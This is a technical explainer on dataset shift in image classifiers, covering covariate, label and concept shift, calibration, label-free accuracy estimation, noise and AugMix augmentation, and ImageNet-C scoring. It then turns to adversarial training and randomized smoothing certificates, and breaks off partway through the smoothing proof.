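# Dataset shift: robust classifiers built with noise, perturbation and rotation, and accuracy estimated without labels

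## Dataset shift and two ways of dealing with it

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It matters a great deal for classifiers, which assign each input (a scan, a sentence, a row of measurements) to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, on test data kept out of training. This accuracy is a reliable forecast only for data of the same kind. When the data change, accuracy usually falls, and nobody can tell by how much just by looking at the model's answers.

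A medical study gives an idea of the size of the problem. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained groups of five neural networks to classify ultrasound images of thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. The images came from a public collection of 5,000, and the networks correctly classified 88.8% of those held back for testing. The team then trained another group of the same design, froze it, and tested it on 614 images from a second public collection, where its accuracy was 66.8%. A clinic that relied on the 88.8% figure but had patients like those in the second collection would have seen about three times as many errors as it expected.

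### What changes when data shift

A distribution gives every pair of an input x and a label y a probability, p(x, y). The source distribution, p, produced the training data. The target distribution, q, produces the data in use. Any such joint probability splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often an input occurs, p(y | x) is the probability of each label for that input, p(y) is how common each class is, and p(x | y) is how inputs are distributed within a class. The standard kinds of shift change one factor in a pair, either p(x) and p(y | x) or p(y) and p(x | y), and keep the other fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out this scheme in a table.

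Covariate shift changes the joint distribution from p(x) p(y | x) to q(x) p(y | x). The distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of an online textbook on deep learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs that then has to classify cartoons of the same animals.

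Label shift changes p(y) p(x | y) into q(y) p(x | y). The class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) used a medical example to motivate this setting in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. However, p(y | x) does change. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a fever, as do 10% of people without flu. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 30% probability of having flu. In winter, when 20% of patients have flu, that probability rises to 67%.

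In that example, the share of feverish patients rises from 13.5% to 24%. A covariate shift could produce the same rise if a neighboring clinic began sending over its feverish patients and only 30% of them had flu. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot separate the two explanations. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that unlabeled target data do not determine accuracy without some assumption about the shift.

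Concept shift changes p(x) p(y | x) into p(x) q(y | x), so the same input now has different label probabilities. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the name in one region gets it wrong in another. D2L gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped but the pictures stay the same, so unlabeled pictures cannot reveal the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, ranks concept shift as the hardest kind because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

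Real shifts tend to be mixtures of several types, which can be roughly separated in the thyroid figures. Malignant nodules made up 71.5% of the first collection and 38.4% of the second. The networks were better on malignant images (94.9% right) than on benign ones (73.6%), so a smaller malignant share lowers overall accuracy. Had nothing else changed, accuracy on the second collection would have been 0.384 × 94.9% + 0.616 × 73.6%, or about 82%. Label shift therefore accounts for perhaps 7 of the 22 percentage points lost, though this split is approximate because the two sets of figures come from separately trained networks. The rest of the loss came from lower accuracy within each class, which fell to 82.2% on malignant images and 57.1% on benign ones. The images came from different sources, and Sadib and colleagues had to crop the nodules differently, using boxes in one collection and traced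 outlines in the other. It is unclear from these figures whether there was also some concept shift, with the same image receiving a different diagnosis in the two collections.

The size of the visible change in the inputs is a poor predictor of how much a classifier's performance drops. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) made an obvious change to images of handwritten digits by blacking out the corners, but a simple network's accuracy stayed near 100%, presumably because the digits sit in the middle. Ginsberg also trained a heart-disease classifier on nine variables from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The variables looked similar in the two groups when plotted one at a time, yet the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random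 healthy one, fell from 0.85 to 0.42. Ginsberg treats this as covariate shift, but random guessing scores 0.5, and a lower result suggests that the relation between the measurements and the disease may also have changed.

Dataset shift can be synthetic or natural. Researchers make a synthetic shift by applying a known operation, such as noise or blur, to existing test data. This takes little effort, the strength is adjustable, and the old labels still apply unless the distortion is so heavy that nobody could recognise the object. A natural shift comes from collecting data at another place, at another time or from another source. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them attached to false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. A detector called PE-518 had averaged 95.0%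 balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, on eight earlier test sets. On the new images it scored 60.6% and caught only 23% of the fakes. Label shift cannot explain the drop, because a change in class frequencies does not affect balanced accuracy.

Good behavior under synthetic shift often fails to carry over to natural shift, which is why it matters which of them an experiment used.

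### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers produce a probability for every class, and the probability of the class they pick is their confidence. A model is calibrated if predictions made with confidence c are correct a fraction c of the time. If a calibrated model classifies 100 images with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60%, it gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, or 150 of 200. Its accuracy is 75%, which equals its average confidence, as is always the case for a calibrated model.

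A model is calibrated with respect to a particular distribution, and dataset shift can break that calibration. Label-free accuracy estimation (estimating accuracy on target data whose labels are unknown) therefore takes more than averaging the model's confidences. Suppose that on new images the same model reports the same confidences but gets only 70 and 50 right. Its accuracy is now 60%, while its average confidence is still 75%. Using that average as the estimate gives an estimation error, the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, of 15 percentage points. Something similar happened to the thyroid networks, whose stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 points on the first collection and 19.0 on the second.

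The direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the model. Older networks were mostly overconfident, and shift made them more so. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on source data. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset this underconfidence, so the newer models' calibration improved as the images became more degraded. It would be unwise to rely on this effect. The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted on labeled source data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, it cut ConvNeXt's average gap from 9.4 points to 1.6, but on the most heavily corrupted images it left EVA's gap 3.4 points wider than it was without scaling.

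Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied natural shifts, such as new scanners, patient populations and ways of staining tissue. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on the source data. A developer who does not know whether the data will shift therefore has to choose whether to prioritize calibration on the source data or under shift.

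### Changing the model or measuring its errors

One response to dataset shift is to change the model so that it makes fewer errors on the target data. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) surveys this work for image models. The basic method is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training examples while keeping their labels. Adversarial training uses the alteration of each example, within a set limit, that the model handles worst. Certified defenses add a proof that small alterations cannot change the model's answer.

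The other response leaves the model unchanged and measures how often it is wrong. Labeling a sample of the target data is the obvious method and seems the best one where labels are affordable, but labeling is often too expensive, particularly when the data keep changing. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, complain that machine-learning systems "fail silently" where ordinary software would raise a warning. They also point out that distributions shift constantly and that many shifts do no harm, so an alarm that goes off at every change is not much use. The operator needs to know how much accuracy the model has lost. Garg and colleagues try to estimate this from unlabeled target data and state that improving the classifier is not their aim.

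Success at making a classifier robust implies nothing about success at estimating its accuracy, or the reverse. PE-518 is a fragile detector whose accuracy on circulating pictures is well known. It scored 60.6% on 1,238 labeled images, with about two points of sampling error, but knowing this did not make it better. Ginsberg's digit network is robust to blackened corners, but someone who had only the altered digits and no labels could not have checked that. Which of the two a user needs depends on the decision. A hospital that has to use some classifier wants fewer errors, whereas one deciding whether to switch a classifier off needs to know its accuracy.

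### Four strengths of claim

Work on both responses comes with claims of very different strength, and the word "guarantee" can hide the difference.

A proof about one input is certain but narrow. It typically establishes a certified radius, a distance around the input within which the predicted class cannot change. If a model classifies an ultrasound image of a nodule as benign, no alteration smaller than the radius will change the prediction to malignant. The proof does not show that the prediction is correct, so the nodule may still be malignant. It also does not cover changes larger than the radius, which a new scanner may well cause.

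A proof about accuracy on a population covers the whole target distribution at once. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a bound of this form:

target error ≤ source error + A × (covariate shift) + B × (concept shift)

The theorem measures covariate shift as roughly the average distance the source inputs would have to move to become the target inputs. For concept shift, it pairs target inputs with nearby source inputs and compares their label probabilities. Earlier bounds compared the labels at the same input, but the source's label probabilities have no definite meaning at inputs the source never produces. The factors A and B depend on how steeply the model's output and the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) can change, and the theorem requires both to change at a limited rate. Error here means average loss, but a limit on average loss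 also limits the error rate. If the loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the true label, 0 or 1, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.5, so an average loss of at most 0.2 means an error rate of at most 40%.

The bound has two practical weaknesses. Estimating the concept-shift term requires labels from the target, which are usually unavailable. The bound can also be correct but too high to be useful.

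Estimates that are correct only if a stated assumption holds are more common in practice. Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, under which the classifier's error rates for each class stay the same. The share of target inputs that it assigns to each class can then be used to calculate how common the classes are. They prove that this estimate converges on the truth as data accumulate, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. The assumption was false for the thyroid networks, which labeled 58% of the second collection malignant. With the old error rates (94.9% of malignant images flagged, and 26.4% of benign ones), the equation gives a malignant share of 46% and hence an accuracy of 83%. The true values were 38.4% and 66.8%, so the accuracy estimate was about 17 points too high. The 58% figure could not have been used to detect the problem, because any flagged share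 between 26.4% and 94.9% fits some mixture of the two classes.

The last approach relies on a regularity observed on benchmarks, with no proof that it must continue. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold on source data and estimate accuracy as the share of target inputs above it. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a wide range of image and text datasets. Their impossibility result implies that the method must fail on some shifts, and we cannot tell from its good results on past benchmarks whether the next dataset will involve one of them.

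## Training on noisy and altered images, tested on ImageNet-C

The simplest way to prepare a classifier for poor images is to show it poor images during training. This works for the kind of damage it has practiced on. The harder question is whether it also helps with other kinds, and for image classifiers the usual test is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by damaging ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways:

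- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognizable, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. Like ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C is a synthetic shift. It applies the same corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

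### How the benchmark scores a model

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For a corruption c, add up the model's error rates E at the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, measured average error rates on foggy images of 54.2% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 81.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is therefore 66%, and its mCE is 76.7.

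A model that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so a falling mCE need not mean that models withstand damage better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each model's error rises from clean to corrupted images, again relative to AlexNet. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, meaning that corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though its clean error was only 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

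Developers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but should keep ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions out of training and say so if they did not. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, as people easily do when a new photo filter appears. Developers can use four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

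### Gaussian noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Training with Gaussian noise adds random noise to each image before the network classifies it. For each color channel of every pixel, the program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to the pixel value, and clips the result to the pixel range of 0 to 1. The label stays the same, and the rest of training is the same as with clean images. Each image gets new noise every time it is used, so memorizing one noisy copy doesn't help.

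Christopher Bishop showed in 1995, in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, that small input noise acts like a penalty on the model's sensitivity. Take a model with a single numerical output f(x) and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Add Gaussian noise δ whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². A Taylor expansion gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient, which tells how steeply the output changes with each input, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Now square the error and average over the noise. The terms with a single δ vanish, because the noise is positive as often as negative. The average of (g·δ)² is σ²‖g‖², and the average of δᵀHδ is σ² tr H, where tr H is the sum of H's diagonal entries. Up to terms of order σ⁴, this leaves

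average noisy loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) tr H

Over the whole dataset, the last term is close to zero if the model's output is close to the average label for each input, and squared loss moves a flexible model toward that average anyway. That leaves the ordinary loss plus σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With σ = 0.1, the gradient term adds 0.09 to the loss of a model whose output has slope 3 and 0.01 to the loss of one with slope 1. Training therefore favors the flatter model unless the steeper one's ordinary loss is lower by more than 0.08.

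Most classifiers use a different loss, cross-entropy, for which a similar expansion gives a similar penalty. A more serious limitation is that the expansion assumes small noise. The noise that worked best on ImageNet has σ = 0.5, half the distance from black to white, and at that level the expansion shows at most the direction of the effect.

### Does practice on one kind of noise help with another?

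Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-type networks on one distortion each and tested them on others. Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and worsened it on some. The most striking failure was between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other, although both kinds of image look grainy to people. The team also trained nine networks on half uniform noise and half one other distortion, but these were not generally robust either.

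Two years later Rusak and colleagues got a much better result from plain Gaussian noise. They took a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training and trained it further, adding noise to half the images in each batch. They also tuned σ and found that a single value of about 0.5 worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

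Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so accuracy without the three noise types is more informative. On the other 12 corruptions, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The gains were widespread but uneven. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on frosted-glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression, but it did not change on brightness or contrast and fell by about two points on fog.

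Rusak and colleagues help reconcile the two studies by pointing out that the 2018 experiments used far heavier noise. A 2019 study found only weak benefits after training a different network from scratch, with noise of random strength on every image. When Rusak's team tried training from scratch, their results got worse too. Noise training can therefore improve accuracy on other corruptions, but whether it does depends on the strength of the noise and probably on starting from a network that already works on clean images. Rusak's team also trained a second network to produce the pixel noise that most confused the classifier, but this more elaborate noise added little, raising accuracy on the 12 other corruptions only to 47.7%.

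### AugMix: many mild alterations at once

If a network tends to memorize the particular distortion it sees, an obvious remedy is to make the distortions so varied that there is nothing to memorize. The difficulty is that stacking many operations soon yields images that look like nothing in particular. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, solved this by blending. For each training image, the procedure is:

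1. Build three chains, each of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of color levels. The strength of each operation is random as well.
2. Apply each chain to the original and average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the steps to get a second altered version.

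The network then classifies all three images, the original and the two blends. The loss has two parts:

loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

L is the ordinary classification loss on the original, p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the three images, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three sets of probabilities from their average, M. With two classes, suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one blend and 0.6 on the other. Then M is 0.8 for "cat" and the JS divergence is about 0.06. If all three probabilities were 0.9, it would be zero. This consistency loss trains the network to give the same answer for all three versions, whereas ordinary augmentation only trains it to give the right label for each.

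Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet. Standard training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations without blending cut this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss to them cut it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the variety of operations, but blending and the consistency loss also helped. On ImageNet-C, the method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, and clean error fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

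It also improved calibration. Averaged over four network designs, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 23.0 points to 8.5.

### Why noise training helps with blur and hurts in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, offered a frequency-based explanation for the uneven gains. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Many kinds of blur also remove or change high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter low ones.

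Standard networks use fine detail that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the high frequencies, leaving features almost invisible to the eye, and it still reached about 50% accuracy. Noise masks this detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to rely more on low frequencies. It should therefore become more robust to corruption of fine detail but more fragile when the low frequencies change.

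To test this, the team added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same total energy, and recorded the error at each frequency. The standard network failed at all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest. Results on CIFAR-10-C were similar. Noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise but lowered it from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast.

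The size of the improvement also depends on the score used. Average accuracy over the corruptions rose from 77% to 83%, but the mCE, with the standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, fell only from 100 to 98. It fell so little because the mCE uses ratios of errors, and errors on contrast had more than doubled.

Training on noise does not always cause a large loss on fog and contrast. On ImageNet, the noise training of Yin and colleagues lowered accuracy by about ten points on fog and nine on contrast, while that of Rusak and colleagues lowered it by two points on fog and none on contrast. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which may have preserved the network's handling of low-frequency patterns, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

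The frequency account is a fair predictor for fine-grained damage but a poor one for fog. If frequency were all that mattered, training on noise with fog's frequency profile would improve accuracy on fog. But when Yin and colleagues trained on such noise, accuracy in the heaviest fog dropped from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain little there, but not low frequencies, which hold most of the picture. Varied training images did help with fog. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, reached 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations.

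### Where the scores stand now

The small-image version of the benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, leaves little room for improvement. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) reported 93.54% accuracy on it, against 97.01% on the clean images. The previous best method on a public leaderboard, NoisyMix, reached 92.78% on CIFAR-10-C.

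Their recipe mixes a million artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with the real training pictures. It then repaints a share of both in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces the textures but keeps the shapes, and applies TrivialAugment, which picks one operation per image at random from a list of 14. The best CIFAR-10 version also adds noise and blanks out random patches. The repainted pictures score much worse than the originals on the usual measure of image quality, but they make better training material. This is probably because the generated images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, so losing the textures does no harm. Each pass through the data takes about 2.7 times as much computing time.

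Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. The same approach reached 74.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet, it reached only about 50% on corrupted images, compared with 74.7% on clean ones.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also change the network's internals, working on full-size ImageNet. They find the channels whose output changes least between a clean image and its corrupted version, typically keep the steadiest half, and fill the other half with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the kept channels' filters. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4. It also lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-base, a newer network with a modern training recipe, from 53.6 to 50.7, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 84.0% to 82.9%. The newer network and recipe reduced mCE far more than the added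 method did.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the method has the same name. AugMix with a ResNet-50 has an mCE of 68.4 in the original work, 65 in Rusak and colleagues' tests of the published weights, and 72.8 in Yang and colleagues' comparison. That spread is wider than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

### Do overlapping augmentations inflate the scores?

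ImageNet-C is meant to measure how models cope with corruptions they haven't seen. If the training alterations resemble the test corruptions, a good score may reflect that resemblance. Much evidence shows that resemblance raises scores. In the Gaussian-noise experiment of Rusak and colleagues, the three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about six of the ten points gained. The team also tried drawing σ from the levels that ImageNet-C uses for its Gaussian noise. Accuracy on that corruption rose from 58% to 67%, but accuracy on the 12 corruptions outside the noise group fell from 47.1% to 45.2%. The model got better at all three noise types and worse at nine of the other 12 corruptions, and its overall score hardly changed (49.2% against 49.4%).

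To keep AugMix from training on the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped contrast, color, brightness and sharpness changes, along with an operation that cuts out patches, and used no noise or blur. This is a sound precaution, but the remaining operations can still resemble test corruptions. AugMix keeps posterizing, which reduces the number of color levels, and Rusak and colleagues note that it looks much like the JPEG corruption. Later methods are sometimes less strict. Siedel and colleagues left the test's noise types out of their added noise, but the standard TrivialAugment operations include brightness and contrast (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*), which are both test corruptions.

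A better check is to use new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, made ten more types for each dataset, among them checkerboards, sparkles, ripples and the bending of light by water. If overlap explained everything, the gains would vanish on these. The figures of Siedel and colleagues for their basic recipe, without the extra noise and blanked patches, allow the comparison:

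| Dataset | Original 15 corruptions, standard → new training | Ten newer corruptions, standard → new training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6% → 91.4% (+20) | 70.5% → 86.1% (+16) |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1% → 71.1% (+23) | 46.7% → 61.6% (+15) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 24.7% → 49.3% (+25) | 31.0% → 44.7% (+14) |

About 55% to 80% of the gain remains on the newer set of corruptions. The comparison is rough, because the two sets differ in difficulty and the newer one still contains some noise and blur. But it suggests that most of the improvement is real and that the original benchmark overstates it, more so on the harder datasets.

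On full-size ImageNet, how well the gains carry over to newer corruptions varies by method. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.9 on the original corruptions and by 4.6 on the newer ones, so its exclusions seem to have worked. TrivialAugment lowered it by 6.4 and 3.9. Adding their own method to AugMix lowered the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on the original corruptions but raised it slightly on the newer ones, from 74.8 to 75.4.

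A paper can also report results with and without the overlap, which seems the most informative practice. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, did so for a system that spots missing or wrongly combined parts in product photographs. When they darkened or zoomed out some of the test images, the AUC of one of the strongest existing detectors fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. Their own system scored 94.1% when trained with similar brightness and zoom changes and 92.5% without them, so overlap explains only 1.6 points of its score. They make no claim about real changes of lighting or camera position.

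Overlap between training and test distortions is a fault only if the claim is about unseen distortions. When the distortion is known in advance, it makes sense to train on it. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, trained a separate network for each distortion, including one that deletes 90% of the pixels, and tested each network on the same type and severity of distortion. That approach suits a sensor with a known defect, but the test doesn't show how a network would handle a different distortion.

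### What the training guarantees

None of these methods comes with a proof about a corruption it did not sample. For the alterations it did sample, a developer can get an ordinary statistical guarantee. If a network classifies 60% of 10,000 fresh test images correctly, each with newly drawn Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, then its accuracy on further images from the same source with the same noise is within about one percentage point of 60%, at 95% confidence. This covers the average only. The network may get a particular image right under one draw of noise and wrong under the next, and Bishop's penalty does not prevent that, because it limits the average slope at the training images and leaves room for a steep slope at any given test image. (Noise can be used to certify single predictions, but this takes a further procedure at prediction time and a proof.)

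The guarantee no longer holds if the alteration changes, whether to a different σ, from uniform to salt-and-pepper noise, or to photographs from another source. An ImageNet-C score does not extend the guarantee to these cases, because it summarizes 75 chosen alterations whose weights do not reflect how often each occurs in a given camera's images. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network would be the wrong choice for a camera on a foggy coast, because it does six points better than the standard network on average but 18 points worse in fog.

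## Adversarial training and certified smoothing against small perturbations

Random noise is rarely the change that harms a classifier most. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, usually too faint for a person to notice, that someone computes to make the classifier wrong. It is mainly a security problem, but a defense against it would also be useful against dataset shift. If no change below a certain size can alter a prediction, then no natural change below that size can either. How much this helps depends on how large natural changes are by the same measure.

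Two measures are standard. Write an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color channel of each pixel, and the perturbation δ as the list of amounts added to them. The l-infinity size is the largest single change. The l2 size is the straight-line distance between the two images:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels and three channels, or 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so one gray level is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising every value by one gray level has an l-infinity size of only 0.004 but an l2 size of about 1.5. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 by both measures. A tight l-infinity limit therefore allows a faint change everywhere but not a single bright dot, while an l2 limit of 1 allows the dot but not the one-level change to every value.

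### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training, which uses the worst allowed variant of each image, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. S can also include other changes, such as rotations up to a fixed angle. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs that the attack produces.

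No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so the training program searches for it by projected gradient descent:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed set around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
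4. Bring any value that has gone past the limit back to it, and repeat from step 2.

Every repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, used seven repetitions, so each update took roughly eight times the usual computation.

Mądry and colleagues ran the search for the worst perturbation from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The loss had many local peaks, which lay far apart but were almost equally high. They concluded that the search comes close to the worst perturbation that any gradient-based attack could find. They also found that a network must be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

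Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 gray levels. Ordinary networks get almost none right under such an attack. The defense also lowered accuracy on clean images to about 87%, compared with about 95% for ordinary training.

Later work raised both figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a fixed set of strong attacks on each submitted model. By 2024 its best CIFAR-10 models, at the same limit of 8 gray levels, got about 74% right under attack and 94% right on clean images. Much of the improvement came from more data and computing power. One model that held the record in 2023, with about 71%, had trained on 50 million artificial images from a diffusion model, a thousand times the number of real ones. At 74%, an attacker could still make the network misclassify about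 one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

### Why surviving attacks is not proof

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the network's answer on an image. Finding one proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed search may have missed one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

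A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a limit of 8 gray levels in either direction leaves up to 17 choices for each, so the number of allowed variants has nearly 3,800 digits. Gradients make the search far better than random guessing, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their restarts do not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. If the inner maximum were known to be low, no allowed attack could succeed. Their search gives only the highest loss it found, which may be below the maximum, and they conjecture that other gradient-based searches will not find a much higher one.

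That conjecture has held up fairly well for adversarial training. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke most of the heuristic defenses, which is a good reason to want a proof of robustness. Some of these defenses had only made the gradients useless to an attacker, without removing the harmful perturbations.

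### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues prove robustness to small perturbations by changing how the classifier makes its prediction. They start with any base classifier f. To classify an image x, they add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of many copies of x, run f on every copy, and return the most common class. This majority vote is a new classifier g, called the smoothed classifier.

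Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The theorem states that g's prediction is the same for every image within an l2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The certified radius R grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class.

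With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker who changes only one value in the image can shift it by 163 gray levels and stay within this radius. If the attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 color image equally, each can shift by 0.64/√150,528, which is about 0.4 of a gray level and less than the smallest step an image file can record. The noise used to produce the certificate has a typical l2 length of 0.5 × √150,528, or 194, about 300 times the radius.

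### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest with two classes, A and B. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length d to the image x. Noisy copies of the original image form a cloud centered on x, and noisy copies of the altered image form a cloud of the same shape centered on x + δ. We know only that f assigns at least a share pA of the first cloud to A, and we want to know how small A's share of the second cloud could be.

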